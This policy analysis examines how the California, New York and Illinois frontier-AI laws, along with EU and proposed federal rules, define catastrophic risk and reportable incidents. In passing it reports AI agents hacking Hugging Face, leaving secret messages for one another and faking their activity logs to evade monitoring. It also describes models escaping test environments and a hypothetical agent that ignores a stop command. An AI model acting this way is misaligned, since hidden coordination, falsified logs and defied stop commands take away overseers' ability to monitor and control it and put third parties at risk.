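Property damage doesn't count for either kind of incident. An agent that ignores a stop command and destroys a $900 million plant without hurting anyone causes no reportable incident. Thieves could copy a model's weights and sell them to a hostile government, and the developer would have no duty to report the theft until it led to an injury. The report would then be too late to serve as a warning, and the developer might never learn that its stolen model was involved in the injury.

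It is less clear when a catastrophic risk "materialises". A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above the threshold, so it probably materialises only when the harm is that large. If a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the release injures only five people, the danger has become real in the ordinary sense. On that reading, though, the developer need not report the attack unless it also involved stolen weights, a loss of control or deception.

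### Why California did not count the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these rules. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson later said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

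The hack caused no injuries and there was no sign of a billion-dollar loss, so it could have qualified only as deception. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

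The law's exception for evaluations covers only deception, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local describes the reporting rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably didn't apply.

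The harder condition is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Models that can do this while hiding their activity seem more likely to carry out a much larger attack that nobody stops in time. A developer could answer that the models were only trying to get the answers to a test, and that breaking into one company falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. Both arguments are reasonable, and the law doesn't specify how much the risk must increase or what to compare it with.

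The Assembly's paper doesn't mention this problem. It describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out deception. It also describes the law as applying to developers with revenues above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

OpenAI has proposed a test that would not depend on whether a risk is catastrophic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would meet this test regardless of the damage it caused, but the test might not cover a model that escaped onto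 the open internet without breaking into anything.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate without an incident report. He opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). When he sued in November, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability is also part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but a foreseeable risk does not meet that definition without the threshold casualties or damage.

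### Fifteen days, 72 hours or 24 hours

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, which under the New York State Senate text run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from the point of reasonable belief. Morrison Foerster notes that an Illinois report must go to the attorney general as well as the emergency management agency.

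If the Hugging Face hack had been reportable in both states, and the reporting period had started when the attack ended on 13 July, the report would have been due by 16 July in New York and 28 July in California. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, between the two deadlines. The company had also noticed irregular activity in May, so the reporting period might have started earlier if that activity was itself reportable.

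All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. When a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that thieves have copied its model's weights and plan to use them in a poison attack tomorrow, the rule does not apply, because nobody has been hurt yet and so the theft does not qualify. These laws don't require the developer to call the police about the planned attack, though most companies surely would. The rule can apply when one person has already been hurt and others are in danger, or when a model's deception qualifies without any injury.

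A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal reporting rule instead. Each law lets its state office designate federal requirements that are at least roughly as strict as its own. New York would still get a copy of every report a developer filed under such a rule. California's law doesn't require a copy, so Cal OES could learn less about incidents than it does now.

### What the state offices know so far

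Cal OES receives the reports through its cybersecurity centre. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents through a confidential online portal. Developers also use the portal to send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

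The public can't obtain these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. New York and Illinois will start publishing similar summaries later.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report. If the first yearly report lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred, companies failed to report them, or serious events fell outside the four reportable kinds.

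According to Ziosi and colleagues, the choices California is still making in implementing the law include how to sort and prioritise incident information. They also argue that the state must ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES.

### A wider definition for whistleblowers

California's whistleblower chapter, which covers all foundation models, has its own definition of "critical safety incident". That definition also includes property damage from stolen or altered weights, with no minimum amount. If a criminal uses a stolen model to defraud someone of $10,000, the theft is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the reporting rules.

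The wider definition mainly affects who is protected, because the chapter covers only employees whose jobs involve the risk of such incidents. A security engineer who guards the weights of a smaller model can therefore qualify, even if she expects a theft to cause nothing worse than financial loss.

California's AI law does little to widen what an employee can disclose with legal protection, because it covers only disclosures about dangers from catastrophic risk and violations of the law itself. A warning that weak security could cost customers $20 million would not concern a catastrophic risk, and might not reveal a violation unless the company was also breaking its own framework. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report that their employer is breaking other laws.

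*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who could qualify for protection. For example, a chatbot engineer with no responsibility for critical safety incidents is not a covered employee, even if she discovers the danger first. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident counts only death or bodily injury from stolen weights, so Illinois appears not to have adopted California's addition of property damage.

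### How companies' frameworks use the definition

A large frontier developer's published framework could address more dangers than the statute requires. Companies have taken different approaches.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, published in December 2025, follows the statutory list closely. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "AI sabotage and loss of control". The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Keeping the two separate lets Anthropic promise more than the law requires without making every promise legally enforceable.

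OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its own threshold for "severe harm", which is far higher than the statute's. Its main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It puts nuclear and radiological dangers in a less developed research category, although the statute treats all four kinds of weapon alike. Self-improvement is not on the statutory list, but it could make several of the listed dangers worse. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its models' escapes.

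In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its Frontier Safety Framework to cover models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Persuasion on that scale could do great harm without involving any of the conduct the laws name.

Promises about such additional harms may not be enforceable. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own "frontier AI framework", but defines the framework as the developer's protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A company that ignored its own policy on manipulation could argue that the policy was never part of the framework, even if the same document contained both. The state could reply that the company published the whole document to comply with the law. The company's argument fits the definition better, although a company that misled customers about its safety practices might still break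 consumer-protection law.

Vague promises are a problem even for dangers that the definition clearly covers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure the companies' written policies, not their behavior, and most of the policies predate SB 53 taking effect.

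Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and tended to focus on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. The laws do little to correct this, because their definitions of catastrophic harm cover only a fixed list of risks. All twelve companies also scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without a measurable meaning. The laws help by setting numbers for the size of the harm, but a full statement of acceptable risk also needs a probability, which they leave to the developer.

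An early dispute showed how hard it can be to prove that a company has broken its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it judged that this model could not. They disagreed about the wording of OpenAI's framework rather than the wording of the law. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

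### Who can change the definition

Each state would have to pass a new law to change its definition of catastrophic risk, though California voters could also do so through a ballot initiative. State offices can recommend changes or interpret the definition, but none can raise or lower the casualty and damage thresholds by itself.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers the law covers, but not of its definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The California Assembly described the review's purpose in September 2025 as keeping "the scope of entities subject to the bill" up to date, which explains the omission. The Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in other laws, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this, then send its recommendations to the legislature. The review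 is much narrower than a spokesperson for Governor Newsom suggested in telling Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

In September 2026 Newsom separately ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include more incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on models that design their own successors. These steps could make the casualty and damage figures less important without changing them, but most would need new legislation.

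New York's office has the most power to act without waiting for the legislature. It can adopt rules to implement the law, so it could settle what "serious injury" means or how to count incidents. It could not lower the threshold from 50 casualties to ten, because a rule can't contradict the statute. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, so it might require developers to report every escape from a test environment, even if nobody was hurt. The power to "consider" a requirement seems to include the power to impose it, though a developer could object, because the words appear in a section on rulemaking and would otherwise have almost no effect.

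SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power and lets it issue regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules. The New York and Illinois offices can use their yearly reports to recommend changes to the definition of catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The override uses the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so it appears to leave cities free to regulate harms outside that definition, such as an accidental failure in a water system, unless another state law prevents them. Illinois municipalities have less room to do this because the state's law bars them more generally from regulating frontier models.

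## Arguments for and against defining catastrophe by numbers

The Chamber of Progress's complaint that SB 53 lacked clear thresholds reflects the usual case for defining catastrophe by numbers, which has three premises:

1. A company that the state can fine must be able to tell in advance what the law requires.
2. Open-ended wording such as "grave harm" makes companies guess, so they report too much or end up in court.
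3. Anyone can check a number.

If the premises hold, a legislature should prefer "more than 50 people" to "mass casualties".

### Fair notice

American constitutional law supports the first premise, because courts can strike down a law so vague that people can't tell what it covers. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. The law's definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The US Supreme Court had tried four times to work out what those words covered before it struck them down as too vague in *Johnson*.

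SB 1047's catch-all clause also put general words about severity after a list, so a developer would surely have cited *Johnson* against it, but would probably have lost. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulations and in laws with civil penalties, partly because a business can study the rules before it acts.

A numerical threshold also gives developers clear notice only if the terms around it are clear. Developers don't know what counts as a "serious injury", a "single incident" or a "material" risk. Depending on what "serious" means, the count for the Tokyo subway attack could be below 50 or above 1,000. Defining that word would give developers more notice than any change to the number.

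### Too many reports or too few

American banks have long followed numerical reporting rules, which require them to report every cash transaction above $10,000 and most transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve a crime. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

The rule that banks must report large cash transactions is clear, but it still produces a very large number of reports, partly because the government has not raised the dollar threshold since the 1970s. The rule on reporting suspicious transactions also has a dollar threshold, but banks must judge what is suspicious, and they often report when in doubt because regulators punish missed reports more than unnecessary ones. The AI laws resemble the second rule because they combine exact figures with words that need judgement.

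Too many reports would also do less harm here, because only a small number of companies train frontier models and a state office could read several hundred reports a year. California has so far had too few. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, notes that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports.

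Only a state attorney general can seek penalties under the three laws, which also weakens the argument that open-ended wording would invite litigation. Such wording would cause more trouble in a law that let victims sue.

### Checking a forecast

Most duties in the three laws apply before anything has gone wrong, so a developer must judge whether its model *could* contribute to more than 50 casualties. Nobody can check that judgement by counting casualties, because that is possible only after a disaster.

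Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much in checking a risk estimate either. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year. The chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent if the estimate is right, and still about 60 percent if the true risk is 5 percent a year. Ten such years would therefore be only weak evidence that the developer had not underestimated the risk fivefold.

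Outsiders can check how the developer reached its forecast by repeating its tests, questioning its assumptions and looking for dangers it missed. SB 53 does little to make this happen. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits will help, but they examine whether a company follows its framework and don't assess the quality of its forecasts.

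A numerical threshold lets outsiders ask every company the same question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of hacking ability at which leading AI companies promise extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's level depends on the additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. One model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's voluntary policy once listed hacking as an area without a settled threshold, but the February 2026 version dropped that listing.

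Under the state laws, all three companies have to address the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 covers cyberattacks even though its voluntary policy no longer sets a level for them. This is an advantage of a statutory definition, though it comes as much from the list of named conduct as from the figures.

### The line at 50

No legislature explained why it chose 50 people or $1 billion. A defender of these thresholds can reply that most legal lines are partly arbitrary. The law needs some voting age, for example, even though nobody can prove that people become fit to vote at 18 rather than 17.

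That reply is enough to defend a threshold of 50 over one of 60, but not over one of five or 5,000, and institutions in other fields have set thresholds across that whole range. A full justification would compare the cost of assessing smaller dangers with the harm that assessment prevents. For a duty to assess and disclose, the extra cost of a lower threshold is probably modest, because the tests that show whether a model could help poison 300 people would also reveal much about whether it could help poison 30.

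Any fixed threshold also treats nearly identical cases differently, here 50 casualties and 51. Bank customers responded to the $10,000 reporting threshold by splitting their cash deposits to stay below it, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. A developer can similarly stay below a casualty threshold by choosing assumptions that bring its estimate to 45 instead of 55.

The threshold is less abrupt in forecasts, however, because the laws cover the risk of exceeding 50 casualties, which can be substantial even if the most likely number is lower. Suppose a developer expects a certain kind of attack to injure about 30 people but sees a one-in-five chance that it would injure more than 50. That chance could still make the risk catastrophic under the law. If new evidence raises the central estimate from 30 to 35, the chance of exceeding 50 rises only slightly. The threshold is most abrupt after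 a disaster, when the developer has to decide whether the harm was large enough to report.

The laws make no distinctions above 50 casualties, so a danger to 51 people triggers the same duties as a danger to five million, and the maximum fine for misleading the public about either is the same. Defenders can answer that the threshold only decides which dangers a company must study, and that the company can then match its safeguards to the scale of each. The laws don't require companies to do this. A legislature could add a second tier without changing the first, for example by requiring outside testing before release when a model could contribute to more than 10,000 casualties.

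### Expected harm

The definition attaches no probability to any of these outcomes. One way to include it is to use expected harm, the number of casualties multiplied by their probability. Suppose that each year model A has a 50 percent chance of causing an incident that kills 40 people, while model B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one that kills 2,000:

- Model A: 0.5 × 40 = 20 expected deaths a year
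- Model B: 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 expected deaths a year

Model A is ten times as dangerous by this measure, but only model B can pose a catastrophic risk under the state laws, because no incident involving model A kills more than 50 people. Even for model B, the developer has to decide whether a chance of 1 in 1,000 is "material".

There are good reasons to single out model B anyway. A city's hospitals may cope with 40 victims but be overwhelmed by 2,000. Regulators and courts would also learn about model A from its frequent accidents, whereas model B might give no warning before its first disaster. These reasons support having a special law for rare, very large harms, but they don't support leaving probability out of that law.

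Anterola and colleagues propose a method for including it when people misuse a model. For each kind of attack, they estimate the number of attempts per year, N, the probability that an attempt succeeds, P, and the average harm from a success, h. The expected harm is

N × P × h

What matters for the threshold is how much the model adds. In an invented example, attackers try to disable hospital computers ten times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time, and kill or injure 300 people with each success. A new model raises the number of attempts to 15 and the success rate to 4 percent:

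- Without the model: 10 × 0.02 × 300 = 60 expected casualties a year
- With the model: 15 × 0.04 × 300 = 180 expected casualties a year

The model therefore adds 120. A developer that measured only the success rate would have missed the additional attempts and found 60.

The method also accounts for how the developer releases the model. If limiting access to screened customers cuts the exposure to a quarter, the added harm falls from 120 to 30. If publishing the model's weights instead doubles the exposure, the added harm rises from 120 to 240. The same model could be below a limit under one kind of release and above it under another.

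Anterola and colleagues would use such estimates to set a common minimum standard. Every company would measure expected harm the same way and act at the same level or sooner. The standard would cover harm over a year, so it could include slow harm that the single-incident requirement excludes. They cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If a model increased that by 0.2 percent, it would add $1 billion of harm annually, but none of it would count under the state laws unless a single incident caused more than $1 billion of property damage. The cybercrime estimate and the legal threshold also measure different things, as Anterola and colleagues note, because the estimate includes spending on defence.

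The main weakness of this approach is the quality of its input numbers. The worldwide estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs to their cyber model themselves, to illustrate the method. They found too little evidence to set any figure for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and proposed watching for a model that breaks the existing trend in AI progress. The method as they apply it also leaves out accidents, so a developer would need separate models for power grids and water systems.

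It would therefore be premature to write a precise expected-harm limit into law. A state could still make developers publish the probabilities behind their judgements, even if those are wide ranges. Outsiders could then see whether a company had dismissed a danger because the harm would be small or because it was unlikely. They can't tell this from an unexplained claim that a risk is "not material".

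### Definitions without a body count

The European Union's AI Act has no casualty figure. Its term "serious incident" covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
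- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition of a serious incident lists results rather than kinds of model behavior, so it includes ordinary mistakes. If a supervised agent plans power cuts badly and someone dies in a heat wave as a result, that one death is enough to meet the definition. A ten-hour power cut alone might not qualify, because it is hard to call such a short disruption irreversible.

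The EU term "serious incident" is best compared with the state laws' "critical safety incident", since both determine what companies report after an incident. The EU counterpart of "catastrophic risk" is "systemic risk". It covers dangers that come from a model's advanced capabilities, could spread widely, and significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

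The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the term more concrete. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other dangers, and the Code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. The first three dangers closely match the list in the state laws, but harmful manipulation and the duty to look for other dangers go beyond it.

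OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, which weakens the claim that developers can't work with a definition that has no numbers. But numbers are still needed under the Code, because each company has to set its own levels of acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues found that companies have mostly done this badly. The EU also has an AI Office that can issue guidance and question a company about its choices. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to interpret SB 53, and exact figures are more useful in a law when no regulator can explain its terms.

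Adding a catch-all clause to the current list would be a smaller change. It could cover infrastructure accidents as severe as the dangers already listed, without also covering the small harms that the European incident definition includes. It would not cover slow harm unless the legislature also removed the single-incident requirement.

The *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot initiative, took another approach. It would have created the California AI Safety Commission, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as an independent state entity with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

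A commission could address job displacement and concentrated power if its mandate included them. Neither is naturally measured in deaths, but numerical thresholds could still help. For example, the commission might act when employment in an occupation fell by a tenth within a year, or when one company controlled a certain share of the country's computing power. It would then have to decide how much of the change came from AI, which is harder than counting the victims of an explosion.

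The table applies each definition to three cases that the current laws exclude or probably exclude.

| Definition | Supervised grid agent errs; 60 die | Model defrauds two million people of $600 each | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | No | Probably not | No |
| Current laws plus a catch-all clause | Probably | Only without the single-incident requirement | Probably not |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes | Depends on "serious harm to property" | Not by itself |
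| EU "systemic risk" | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Expected harm per year | Yes, if the estimate includes accidents | Yes | Only if lost wages count as harm |

### The same figures as a shield for developers

A low threshold usually gives the public more protection because it makes developers study more dangers. It gives the public less protection when a law uses the threshold to limit what victims or governments can do.

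Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of model conduct. To qualify, the developer must have published its safety protocol and transparency report and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore owe compensation if 99 people were killed or seriously injured, but not if 100 were. Lowering the threshold would extend this protection to more disasters. Illinois has not enacted SB 3444, and the law it did pass, SB 315, does not include this protection.

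A draft federal bill from Anthropic uses the figures to limit when the government could block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft, which Politico obtained in October. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. On that description, a model that could help someone release a nerve agent would not qualify, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

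*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports critics' objection that Anthropic's proposal lets technology companies dictate "acceptable body counts". This objection would be unfair to the state laws, because a law that requires companies to study dangers to more than 50 people doesn't permit them to kill 50, and negligence and criminal law still apply. The objection is much stronger against Anthropic's draft, under which the government could not block a model that was about to cause 40 deaths.

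A defender could reply that banning a product is drastic and needs a higher threshold than requiring a report. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to copy a figure from a disclosure law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that under the draft the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

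Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would copy most of the state definition and displace the state laws that definition came from. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), six House members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees.

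The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the two figures, the single-incident requirement and the exclusion of lost equity value. The bill requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives "50+ deaths or serious injuries", which would include exactly 50. Some summaries of the state laws also change the threshold slightly.

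The bill's most important changes are to the weapons category, where it adds "cyber weapon" to the four existing kinds. Depending on what counts as a cyber weapon, which the bill doesn't define, the federal definition could cover a gang that uses a model's help to hack a hospital network. The state laws exclude such an attack because people direct it. The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so help of modest quality could count if it contributed materially to the harm.

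The bill's list of critical safety incidents is much wider than the states' lists. A theft of model weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' hack of Hugging Face, regardless of casualties or deception.

The bill would also take probability into account for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether such a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. They would therefore give more weight to a danger to five million people than to an equally likely danger to 51.

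The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because a company could justify a large risk by predicting large benefits. Suppose a developer expects its model to save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine, and sees a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that the model will help kill five million people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, so the expected benefits outweigh it. Many people would still refuse that gamble, especially if the company could get most of the medical benefit from a safer model.

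The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The Commerce Department could raise but not lower the computing, revenue and spending figures that determine who is covered. It could not change the casualty or damage figures.

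Trahan's office says the July bill's section on state law targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could not impose new duties on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the summary of the July bill mentions no time limit.

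States could still regulate how businesses use AI. California, for example, could set rules for a utility that lets an AI agent run its grid. But a state that wanted developers to assess ordinary infrastructure failures would probably have to persuade Congress to change the definition.

### California's new bills

While the federal bill is in committee, California's legislators want to strengthen SB 53. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for doing so. The Governor linked the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

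Under SB 53, each company decides how much risk is acceptable once a danger fits the definition. The state standards that the agency recommends could limit that choice, even if the definition's figures stayed the same.

On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would put evaluators inside the companies, add real enforcement and lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, and that AI self-improvement "is now treated as a catastrophic risk". The state's November recommendations define self-improvement as a model's ability to design its own successor without human input.

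The effect of this addition depends on how the bill joins self-improvement to the rest of the definition. Let R mean self-improvement, and let the other letters mean what they did earlier: P and D for the two thresholds, I for a single incident and N for named conduct. If self-improvement is only a fourth kind of named conduct, the definition becomes

(P ∨ D) ∧ I ∧ (N ∨ R)

A developer would still have to foresee a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. If self-improvement counts by itself, the definition becomes

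((P ∨ D) ∧ I ∧ N) ∨ R

The law would then cover a model that designs its successor even if nobody could estimate how many people might die. Mowshowitz's summary fits the second formula better. It would also suit the danger better, because the main worry about self-improvement is that people could lose track of what the systems can do, and any casualty forecast would then be unreliable.

AB 1 would make some of the most important duties depend less on the two figures and the single-incident requirement, though Bauer-Kahan's office has announced no change to them. The bill would widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include the losses of control in the summer of 2026. Her office considers it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under SB 53, and the wider definition would settle the question for future attacks of this kind.

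Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. The strictest duties would depend on spending instead of revenue, and would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. State-assigned evaluators would work inside those companies, so outsiders could examine a forecast while it was still useful. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

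Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, uses a different quantity, computing power. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers. Independent reviewers would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the computing power companies use to build more capable systems.

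According to Mowshowitz, the bill would also require minimum spending on safety and security and a delay before companies could use new models for AI research. The state could eventually limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. Other bills introduced the same day include SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the senators' package as a temporary one on self-improving AI.

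Computing power is much easier to check than a forecast of deaths, because a company's machines keep records of their activity. But it is a less direct measure of danger, since some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a state capped research at 40 percent of a company's computing power, the company could still double its research by doubling its total computing power, so the state would need an absolute cap to be sure of slowing the company down.
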